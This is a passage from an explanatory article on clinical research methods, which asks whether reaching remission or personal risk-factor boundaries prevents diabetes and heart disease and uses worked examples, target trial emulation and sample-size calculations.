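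Remission may still be useful even though the US lifestyle group showed no benefit. Suppose remission halves the risk of heart disease, from 10% to 5%, and that 18% of a lifestyle group and 6% of a placebo group reach it. Out of 1,000 people in each group, 91 in the lifestyle group and 97 in the placebo group would develop heart disease. This 6% reduction is well within the range consistent with Goldberg and colleagues' results. When few people reach a goal, a trial of a general programme provides little evidence of the goal's effect on those who do.

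Programmes can change how many people reach remission. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term effects of dietary protein and carbohydrate quality on prediabetes remission*, analysed a trial of two diets in 1,856 people with prediabetes who had just lost at least 8% of their weight. After a year, 26.3% of those tested in the moderate-protein group were in remission, compared with 20.7% in a group that ate more protein and more slowly digested carbohydrates. After three years, by which time 48% of participants had dropped out, the figures were 20.6% and 15.5%. The groups' weight changes were similar, so the diets probably affected blood sugar in some other way. The analysis does not show whether the additional remissions prevented any disease.

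### Normal blood sugar compared with what

A person with prediabetes would want to know whether returning to normal blood sugar is better than staying prediabetic. The Da Qing remission result doesn't show this, because many people in its comparison group had developed diabetes. The group's median blood sugar two hours after a sugary drink was 11.8 mmol/L, above the diabetes threshold of 11.1. In the US trial, the comparison group's median was 8.5, within the prediabetic range, so this problem is much smaller there.

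Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Associations of progression to diabetes and regression to normal glucose tolerance*, had already divided the same 540 Da Qing participants into three groups at the end of the six-year programme and followed them for another 24 years:

| Status after six years | People | Later cardiovascular disease |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 174 | 45.1% |
| **Still prediabetes** | 114 | 48.5% |
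| **Diabetes** | 252 | 64.5% |

People who returned to normal did little better than people who still had prediabetes (hazard ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.66 to 1.40). Nearly all of the difference was between people with diabetes and people without it. This seriously weakens the claim that remission itself protects the heart, but doesn't rule it out. Chen and colleagues used a looser definition of normal, which 174 people met instead of 72, and the interval still allows a reduction in hazard of about a third.

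The return to normal blood sugar was also often temporary. By the end of the 24 years, an estimated 78% of the people who had returned to normal had developed diabetes, compared with 93% of those who still had prediabetes at the landmark. Their diabetes came later, though, and that delay may matter a great deal to a patient.

The choice of landmark affects the result as well. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-diabetes status after diagnosis of impaired glucose tolerance*, compared Da Qing participants with and without diabetes at three dates:

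| Landmark | Without diabetes | With diabetes | Hazard ratio for cardiovascular events, without compared with with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 years** | 469 | 70 | 0.91 (0.65–1.27) |
| **4 years** | 357 | 176 | 0.63 (0.49–0.82) |
| **6 years** | 266 | 254 | 0.59 (0.46–0.76) |

Qian and colleagues conclude that people may need to stay free of diabetes for at least four years to get a significant benefit. But the groups change from one landmark to the next. Many of the 469 people without diabetes at two years developed it soon afterwards, which makes the two-year groups more alike. The 266 who didn't have it at six years had started with lower weight, blood pressure and blood sugar than those who did. The researchers adjusted for these measurements, but people who avoid diabetes for six years probably differ in other ways too. Only 70 people were in the diabetes group at two years, so that comparison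 could also have been too small to detect a real benefit.

### Whether adjustment, dose and a second country settle it

Vazquez Arreola and colleagues knew that the people who reached remission were healthier from the start. In the US trial, these people were about three and a half years younger than the others, and their median HbA1c was already 5.5%, compared with 5.9%. So at least half of them met the HbA1c part of the definition of remission before the trial began. Their median fasting blood sugar was 5.7 mmol/L, just above the limit of 5.6.

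The adjusted hazard ratios in the US trial don't account for starting blood sugar. To account for more of the differences between people who reached remission and those who didn't, the researchers used inverse probability weighting. This method estimates each person's chance of remission from their characteristics at the start, then gives more weight to people whose result was unlikely, such as someone who reached remission despite a poor outlook. If it works, the weighted groups are similar on the characteristics used in the estimate. The hazard ratio after weighting was 0.38 (0.16 to 0.88), so the measured differences do not seem to explain the association.

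This answers the objection that remission was easier for people with better readings, but it accounts less well for differences that were poorly measured, such as fitness or how carefully people followed medical advice. Requiring three normal tests makes a lucky result less likely than requiring a single fasting test would. However, it also selects people whose usual levels are low, and low usual levels may themselves be associated with a healthier heart.

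A second argument for a causal effect is that more seems to be better. Vazquez Arreola and colleagues note that the benefits in Da Qing were closely related to how long people stayed free of diabetes. Confounding can produce the same pattern. In the example with 2,000 people, where crossing 110 has no effect, suppose researchers count how many of three later readings are below 110 and then wait to see who falls ill:

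| Readings below 110 | Risk of disease |
|---|---|
| **None** | 40% |
| **One** | 38% |
| **Two** | 23% |
| **Three** | 12% |

The risk falls with every additional good reading because each one makes it more likely that the person's usual level was low all along.

The agreement between the American and Chinese trials makes chance a less likely explanation. Combining the two trials gave an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.47, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.72. But in both countries, people who started closer to normal were more likely to reach remission, so both results could be too favourable for the same reason. Pooling them makes the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias. Vazquez Arreola and colleagues say that large randomised trials will be needed to confirm the benefit.

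## How the effect of a personal goal could be measured

A randomised trial of personal boundaries would take years. Before starting one, researchers could use existing records to test more strictly the result that Nakamura and colleagues reported, and to estimate what a trial would find.

### Three checks on the retrospective comparison

One check is to leave out the inputs that define the disease, which for diabetes are HbA1c and blood sugar. The researchers would have to fit a new model without them, because step 2 of p-mICE would still change them when it adjusts the other inputs, even if they were kept off the axes. The new model would probably be less accurate and flag somewhat different people. If the false positives no longer improved more often than the true positives, much of the original difference probably came from the overlap between those two readings and the diagnosis. If the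 false positives still improved more often, changes in other measurements, such as triglycerides and waist, would be associated with staying healthy. That would be better evidence than the published comparison, although triglycerides could still be a marker rather than a cause.

Another check is to select people at one checkup and measure change starting from the next. In the earlier example, the readings of people who start at 115 drop by about seven points on average between the first and second checkups, but not between the second and third. The researchers would have to keep everyone they selected, including people whose second reading is already below the boundary. If they kept only those with two high readings, they would again be selecting people whose reading happened to be higher than usual that day.

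This check would have exposed the false benefit in the example with 2,000 people, whose usual levels never change. After the first checkup, readings fall further among people who stay healthy, but between the second and third checkups the average change is zero in both groups. In real data, a difference between the groups over this second period would mean that people's usual levels had changed, though early disease could be the reason. The researchers could make that less likely by counting only diagnoses after the third checkup, as a landmark study would. But Iwaki participants had only about four checkups each, so few diagnoses would be left to count.

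The third check is to move the boundary at random. The researchers could give each participant somebody else's boundary, count the improvements again, and repeat this 1,000 times. If the real boundaries separate the two groups no better than the borrowed ones, their exact position doesn't matter. In the example with 2,000 people, crossing a boundary has no effect wherever it is, but every boundary seems to help:

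| Boundary (mg/dL) | Crossed it, among people who stayed healthy | Crossed it, among people who fell ill |
|---|---|---|
| **106** | 72% | 48% |
| **110** | 88% | 76% |
| **114** | 97% | 95% |

The boundary at 106 looks best because people with a high usual level rarely cross it by chance. If the Iwaki boundaries did better than nearly all the borrowed ones, they would help predict which individuals will stay healthy. A personal boundary on a marker that doesn't cause the disease could also pass this test, so passing can't show that crossing the boundary prevents disease.

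### Planning the analysis as a trial

To estimate an effect from records, researchers can first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as the records allow. This is called target trial emulation. For people like the patient with a blood sugar of 115, the protocol might be:

| | Randomised trial | Emulation with records |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can join** | People without diabetes or diabetes drugs whose predicted risk is above the threshold | The same |
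| **Goal strategy** | Start a 16-lesson lifestyle programme within three months and reach the personal boundary within a year | The same, using attendance records and test results |
| **Usual care** | The clinic's normal care, without the programme | The same |
| **Who gets which strategy** | Decided at random | Decided by patients and doctors, so the analysis must adjust for differences |
| **Start of follow-up** | The day of random assignment | The first day on which a person could have joined |
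| **Outcome** | Diabetes within five years | The same |

The protocol also has to specify the boundary in advance, because a person can have up to 300 diagrams and the boundaries change from year to year. For example, the researchers might choose the diagram for blood sugar and waist, drawn on the first day of follow-up. If they chose later, they might pick a diagram whose boundary the person happened to have crossed.

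In a real trial, researchers could compare everyone assigned to the goal with everyone assigned to usual care, whether or not they followed the plan. An emulation can't estimate this effect if the strategies depend on what people do later. *Comparison of 3 Linezolid Management Strategies for Peripheral Neuropathy*, an emulation about a tuberculosis drug, explains that this is because nobody's strategy is known at the start. It instead estimates the effect of following each strategy.

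### Cloning, censoring and weighting

On the first day, researchers cannot tell who will reach the boundary in month nine and who never will. If they grouped people by whether they later reached it, the comparison would favor the goal group, because its members must have avoided diabetes until they reached the boundary. A three-step method avoids this bias.

The first step is cloning, in which the researchers copy each person's record and put one copy in the goal group and the other in the usual-care group, so that the groups are identical at the start. If a person develops diabetes in month two, before starting the programme, their record is consistent with both strategies, so the case counts in both groups.

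The second step is censoring, in which the researchers stop following a copy once the person's history no longer fits that copy's strategy. They drop the usual-care copy when the person joins the programme. They drop the goal copy after three months if the person hasn't joined, or after a year if the person hasn't reached the boundary.

The remaining copies are no longer alike, because some kinds of people are more likely to reach a goal. The third step corrects for this with inverse probability weighting, which Vazquez Arreola and colleagues also used. If a quarter of the people of a certain kind follow the strategy, each of their remaining copies counts four times.

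Suppose 1,000 people could join, 600 of them physically active and 400 inactive. Nobody develops diabetes in the first year. After that, 10% of the active people and 30% of the inactive people develop it, and reaching the boundary makes no difference.

| | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach the boundary through the programme** | 300 | 80 |
| **Stay in usual care** | 180 | 240 |
| **Join the programme but miss the boundary** | 120 | 80 |

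Without weights, the goal falsely seems to prevent a third of cases, because 54 of the 380 people who reached the boundary develop diabetes (14%), compared with 90 of the 420 in usual care (21%). Half of the active people and a fifth of the inactive people reached the boundary, so each active person's copy in the goal group should count twice and each inactive person's copy five times. The goal group then represents 600 active and 400 inactive people again, and its risk is (30 × 2 + 24 × 5) / 1,000 = 18%. The same calculation for usual care also gives 18%, so the false benefit disappears.

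The weights work here because the records show who was active. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, list three conditions for this kind of analysis:

- Consistency: as in the debate about obesity, a strategy must not have hidden versions with different effects, so the protocol has to name the programme.
- Exchangeability: the records include enough information to account for all the confounders.
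- Positivity: every kind of person has some chance of following each strategy. If a boundary is so far away that nobody with a certain build ever reaches it, no weight can make up for the missing people.

The models that estimate the weights also have to be correct, and they need information from throughout the year. For example, someone who falls ill in month six may stop attending the programme and also become more likely to develop diabetes.

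### A urate target and a haemoglobin target

Wang, Dalbeth and colleagues (2024), in *Target Serum Urate Achievement and Chronic Kidney Disease Progression*, used this method to study 14,792 British patients with gout and moderate kidney disease who were starting a drug to lower urate. The patients had a year to reach the target, a urate level below 6 mg/dL, and 32% did. The estimated five-year risk of severe kidney disease was 10.3% for reaching the target and 12.7% for not reaching it (hazard ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.98).

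The study mainly aimed to check that the target doesn't harm the kidneys, and its result is reassuring. It is weaker evidence that the target protects them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that patients who reached the target may have had better care and followed other medical advice more carefully. They adjusted for changes in weight, habits, other illnesses and medication during the year, but they don't list kidney function among these. If a patient's kidneys got worse that year, urate would have been harder to lower and severe kidney disease more likely, even if urate itself does no harm. Some trials they cite found that urate-lowering drugs protect the kidneys, but four placebo-controlled trials, one in people with gout, found no clear difference. The genetic study described earlier also found no causal effect of urate on kidney disease.

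Reaching a target also depends partly on how the patient's body responds to the drug, and records may contain little information about why one person responds better than another.

*Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* (Birnie, Caskey and colleagues, 2026) defined its strategies by how doctors adjusted the dose of darbepoetin, a drug that raises haemoglobin. For each target range, a protocol set out when doctors should raise or lower the dose, based on recent haemoglobin levels and the response to earlier doses. The researchers dropped a copy when the patient's dose broke this protocol, so a patient whose haemoglobin missed the target despite the right doses still counted as following the strategy.

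The study compared deaths over eight months among 8,628 British dialysis patients. A haemoglobin target of 105–125 g/L had a hazard ratio for death of 0.92 (0.75 to 1.12) compared with 95–115 g/L, so there was no clear difference. For a target of 125–145 g/L it was 1.20 (0.94 to 1.54), which suggests possible harm. An earlier randomised trial, CHOIR, had found harm from a high target in patients not on dialysis.

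Positivity nearly failed for the highest target because doctors rarely aimed so high. Only 8% of the copies in that group were left by the eighth month, and some were weighted to count as more than 40 patients. This made the analysis with uncapped weights too unstable to report. The estimate of 1.20 comes from an analysis that capped the largest 1% of weights. It fell to 1.03 when the researchers capped the largest 10%.

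A protocol for personal boundaries could follow the same approach. For example, it could offer extra lessons to anyone still above their boundary after six months, and metformin to anyone still above it after nine. People who followed the protocol without reaching their boundary would stay in the goal group. The target can still be personal. *HbA1c-based personalization of glucose management in critical illness*, an emulation in Melbourne, includes a strategy of keeping each intensive-care patient's blood sugar within 0.8 mmol/L of that patient's usual level.

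For such an emulation, the researchers would need readings every few months, not just yearly checkups, as well as records of who took part in which programme.

### Predicting a person's risk under each option

Emulations usually estimate average effects, but a patient wants to know their own risk with and without a programme. Estimating these individual risks is called prediction under intervention. The simplest method is to multiply a person's baseline risk by the relative risk from a trial. If the baseline risk is 20% and the relative risk is 0.75, the risk with the programme is 0.20 × 0.75 = 15%.

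The patient at 115 has a predicted risk of 27%. If that is the risk without treatment, and the reductions in the US Diabetes Prevention Program apply to this patient, the risk would be about 11% with the lifestyle programme and 19% with metformin. These estimates don't depend on a target value or on whether blood sugar causes the disease.

Ordinary risk equations can't replace the trial results. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* explains this for PREVENT, a set of American equations. PREVENT gives a higher risk for a systolic pressure below 110, probably because illness can lower blood pressure. A person who took goals from the equations might therefore try to raise their blood pressure.

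Wang, Koshiaris and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and harms of antihypertensive treatment*, estimated the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular disease, and of harms such as serious falls, for each of 5.6 million people in England. They then applied relative effects from trials of blood-pressure drugs to these risks. For every 1,000 people treated for ten years, the drugs would prevent eight cardiovascular events (95% confidence interval 1 to 14) and cause two serious falls (−4 to 10). The drugs would also cause more cases of low blood pressure needing hospital treatment than they would prevent cardiovascular events, although the low blood pressure cases are usually less serious.

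The researchers tested the cardiovascular model on 3.8 million people whose data they hadn't used to build it. The number of events over ten years matched the predictions almost exactly, and the model ranked people well. But this test covers only the baseline risk. Nobody checked whether the drugs prevent eight events per 1,000 in this population, and the calculation assumes the drugs have the same relative effect on everyone. About a third of the people were already taking such drugs, so their baseline risk already reflected treatment. The results also changed when the researchers used relative effects from other studies.

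Another study, *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, combined baseline risks with trial results for statins in Chinese populations. It based eligibility on predicted benefit as well as predicted risk.

A model can count part of a drug's benefit twice when it predicts risk at a follow-up visit. Suppose someone has a systolic pressure of 140 and a risk of 20%, and a drug with a relative risk of 0.75 would reduce that risk to 15%. A year later, the drug has lowered their pressure to 130. The model gives a risk of 17% for that pressure, then multiplies it by 0.75 because the person is taking the drug. The result is about 13%, which is too low because the 17% already includes part of the drug's benefit. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the pre-treatment reading, here 140, in the model.

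They also developed a more flexible model that calculates a treatment's effect from the changes it makes to risk factors such as weight and blood pressure. It assumes that two treatments that change a risk factor by the same amount have the same effect on disease through that factor. The model can include other effects of a treatment, such as the rise in blood pressure caused by the drug torcetrapib, but only if researchers know about them.

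This causal model predicted the actual outcomes of 4 million British patients less accurately than the team's earlier models. To fix this, the team used an ordinary predictive model for a patient's first visit and the causal model only for later changes, which reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points. That is a good result for predictions under the care patients actually received, but it doesn't test predictions of what would have happened under a different treatment.

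### Testing predictions under an intervention

Researchers can also estimate the baseline risk and the effect of treatment from the same records. Boyer and colleagues used data from an American study of 4,149 people to predict the ten-year cardiovascular risk of people who never start a statin. They gave extra weight to people who stayed off statins but resembled those who started. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary model that did not account for statin use.

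Testing such a model requires the same care as building it. In one of their simulations, Boyer and colleagues knew what would happen to everyone without treatment. They measured each model's average squared error, which is lower for better predictions:

| | Ordinary model | Model for no treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Error in an ordinary test** | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| **True error if nobody had treatment** | 3.6 | 1.0 |

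The wrong model scored better on the ordinary test because many people in the test data had received treatment. When the researchers tested the models only on untreated people, weighted to represent everyone, they got the true errors of 3.6 and 1.0.

In the statin data, the difference was smaller. The ordinary model had a slightly lower error in an ordinary test (0.069 against 0.072), and the statin-free model had a slightly lower error when the researchers estimated errors without statins (0.087 against 0.090). Three ways of estimating these errors gave noticeably different results, which suggests that at least one of the supporting models was wrong.

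The problem can also affect the choice of a threshold. In *Age and sex specific thresholds for risk stratification of cardiovascular disease*, about 20% of people started statins during follow-up, so the researchers estimated what would have happened without statins before comparing thresholds. Otherwise, a threshold might have seemed to flag too many people partly because statins had kept some of them healthy.

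A randomised trial of a treatment is a simpler test. As van Amsterdam and colleagues explain, random assignment lets researchers directly compare the risk predicted under treatment with the outcomes of people who received it, and do the same for the untreated group. To test a phase diagram's predictions this way, researchers would need to randomly assign people to an intervention that changes the measurements on its axes.

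### Designing a randomised test of personal goals

A trial could enrol people for whom the model predicts diabetes, give half of them personal boundaries and compare how many in each half develop the disease. If only the half with boundaries had a coach, the trial would mainly measure the effect of coaching. The lifestyle programme in the US trial prevented diabetes without any personal boundaries.

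Both groups therefore need the same programme, with the same number of lessons, the same frequency of tests and the same rules for prescribing drugs. Coaches would work towards personal boundaries in one group and towards guideline goals, such as losing 7% of body weight, in the other. Adding a third group with usual care could show how much the whole programme helps, but only a comparison of the first two groups can show whether the personal goals add anything.

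The personal goals won't always be stricter than the guideline goals. The boundary for the patient at 115 is 110, but a normal fasting blood sugar is usually below 100. A patient who stopped trying at 109 could end up worse off than with the guideline goal. The researchers should compare the two sets of goals before the trial, because they can't learn much from people whose goals would be nearly the same.

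Researchers should compare everyone in the groups as assigned, not only the people who reach their goals. Regression to the mean would then affect both groups equally. The staff who diagnose diabetes shouldn't know who had which goal. Drugs that lower blood sugar can hide diabetes, so everyone should be tested again after a break from them. With a longer follow-up, researchers could also count cases of heart and kidney disease.

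Coaches who learn to use the diagrams might also apply them to patients in the other group. To prevent this, the researchers could assign whole clinics at random, in a cluster randomised trial.

The number of participants depends on how many people would develop diabetes with guideline goals (p₁) and with personal goals (p₂). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

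n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

In the Iwaki test data, 24 of the 62 records with a prediction of diabetes (39%) were followed by it within three years. If personal goals reduced this by a quarter, to 29.25%, each group would need

7.84 × (0.238 + 0.207) / 0.0975² ≈ 370 people.

But 39% is probably too high for a group that also has coaching. If coaching alone lowered it to 25%, the trial would need almost twice as many people:

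| Diabetes with guideline goals | People per group to detect a 25% reduction | People per group to detect a 10% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| **39%** | About 370 | About 2,400 |
| **25%** | About 680 | About 4,500 |

The right-hand column is more realistic because the 58% reduction in the US trial came from comparing a whole programme with a placebo, whereas this trial would compare two sets of goals within the same programme. The 39% is based on only 62 records, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 28% to 51%.

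Assigning whole clinics to groups would require even more participants, because patients of the same clinic tend to have similar results. With 20 participants per clinic and a correlation of 0.02 between their results, each group would need 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38 times as many people, or about 510 instead of 370. The study would also need extra participants to make up for those who drop out.

Finding participants would also be a large job. The model predicted diabetes for about 4% of the Iwaki test records. Even if everyone it flagged agreed to join, a trial with two groups of 370 would require about 19,000 checkups of people without diabetes, and one with two groups of 4,500 would require over 230,000. A project like Iwaki could not provide enough checkups for the larger trial, but Osaka's public health insurance, with 600,000 a year, could.

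In 2022, Nakamura and colleagues wrote that testing methods like theirs on future patients "is yet to be addressed". An earlier proposal with a similar aim, *Large Cohort Data Based Cost-Effective Disease Prevention Design Strategy*, used data from the Strong Heart Study to set goals for preventing diabetes, based on the measurements of similar people who had stayed free of it. The paper assumes that differences in measurements between people who developed diabetes and people who didn't caused the different outcomes. A trial would need to test that assumption.

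A trial also has to measure disease, not just the model's output. *Personal-MetaboHealth, an actionable health check in middle age* describes a health score that predicts when people will develop heart or metabolic disease. On average, a three-month lifestyle programme did not change the score (a change of 0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11), although the paper reports an improvement among people at risk. Regression to the mean could produce some improvement in a group with poor starting scores. Even a real improvement in the score wouldn't show that the programme had prevented any disease.

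### Accuracy after people start using the goals

Clinics usually monitor a model by checking whether its predictions remain accurate. This can be misleading for a model that sets prevention goals, because the goals are meant to prevent the disease it predicts, which would make those predictions wrong.

Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 people. Without goals, 30% of these 200 develop the disease, as do 5% of the other 800. The clinic then gives the 200 people personal goals. The table shows what would happen if the goals did nothing, halved the risk or raised it to 40%:

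| | No effect | Goals halve the risk | Goals raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged people who fall ill** | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| **Flagged people who stay healthy** | 140 | 170 | 120 |
| **AUC** | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The model looks worst when the goals work and best when they do harm.

The same problem arises with other treatments. In the final 2025 version of their paper on harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when a change in AUC is a good sign. They assume that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into two groups, only one of which now gets treatment. If doctors used to treat no one and now treat high-risk patients, a lower AUC means the model helped and a higher AUC means it did harm. If they used to treat everyone and now treat only high-risk patients, the reverse is true.

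In the simulations, using some models harmed patients even when the treatment's effect was moderate and similar for everyone. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. A model's accuracy on past data didn't show whether using it would help or harm patients.

Calibration can mislead in the same way. The researchers prove that, under similar assumptions, a model that was well calibrated before doctors used it can stay well calibrated only if it didn't change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect. In the example, flagged people have a predicted risk of 30%. If 30% of them still fall ill after a few years with personal goals, the goals haven't reduced their average risk.

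A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the goals work, because the clinic might have started seeing different patients or a laboratory might have changed its blood test. To test whether a model helps, Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a cluster randomised trial and don't recommend routinely using changes in AUC. They also criticise American and European guidance on medical AI for focusing its monitoring on predictive performance.

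A health service that has already decided to introduce personal goals could start them at some clinics, chosen at random, a year or two before the others. The later clinics would show how many people fall ill without the goals during that time. Comparing one clinic before and after the change is less reliable, because new drugs or better general care could reduce disease in the same years.

Updating the model can stop it from flagging people who would benefit from a goal. If the goals halve the risk and the clinic refits the model to the new records, the predicted risk for flagged people will fall from 30% to 15%. With a threshold of 20%, the model would no longer flag similar people, so they wouldn't get the goals that had lowered the risk. To avoid this, the clinic has to record who received a goal and make sure that the model still predicts the risk without one.
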